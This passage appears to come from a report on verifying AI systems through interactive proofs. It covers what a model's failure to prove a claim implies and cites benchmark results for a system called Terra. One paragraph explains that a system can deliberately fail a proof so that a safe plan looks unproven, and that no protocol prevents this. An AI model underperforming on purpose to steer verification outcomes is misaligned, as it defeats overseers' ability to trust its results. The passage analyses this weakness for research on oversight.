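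When a model fails to prove an answer, the answer is often still correct. In Amit and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on proofs without intermediate steps failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% of its answers were wrong. About 97% of the failures were therefore on correct answers.

Every claim in Shu and colleagues' benchmark is true, so a model that fails a task has failed to prove a true claim. With practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave enough time for the final answer, Terra completed 14 of the 40 interactive tasks, up from 9 without it. It completed 22 when the researchers described how each problem was constructed and outlined a strategy.

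The system's failure to prove a claim is stronger evidence that the claim is false when the system proves more of the true claims of that kind. Suppose that half of all claims are true and the system never proves a false one. If it proves 60% of the true claims, a claim it fails to prove still has a 29% chance of being true. If it proves 96% of them, the chance is about 4%.

This calculation assumes that the system tries to succeed. Soundness prevents a dishonest prover from getting a false claim accepted, but no protocol can stop the prover from getting a true claim rejected, since it only has to send a wrong message. A system that wants a safe plan to look unproven can fail the proof deliberately, without risk of contradiction unless someone else can prove the claim.

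To establish that a claim is false, the verifier should ask for a proof of its negation. For a quantified formula, the prover can use Shen's protocol to show that the value is 0. In the six-move game, it can present a strategy that lets the second player prevent a win. If the system proves neither the claim nor its negation, the question remains open.
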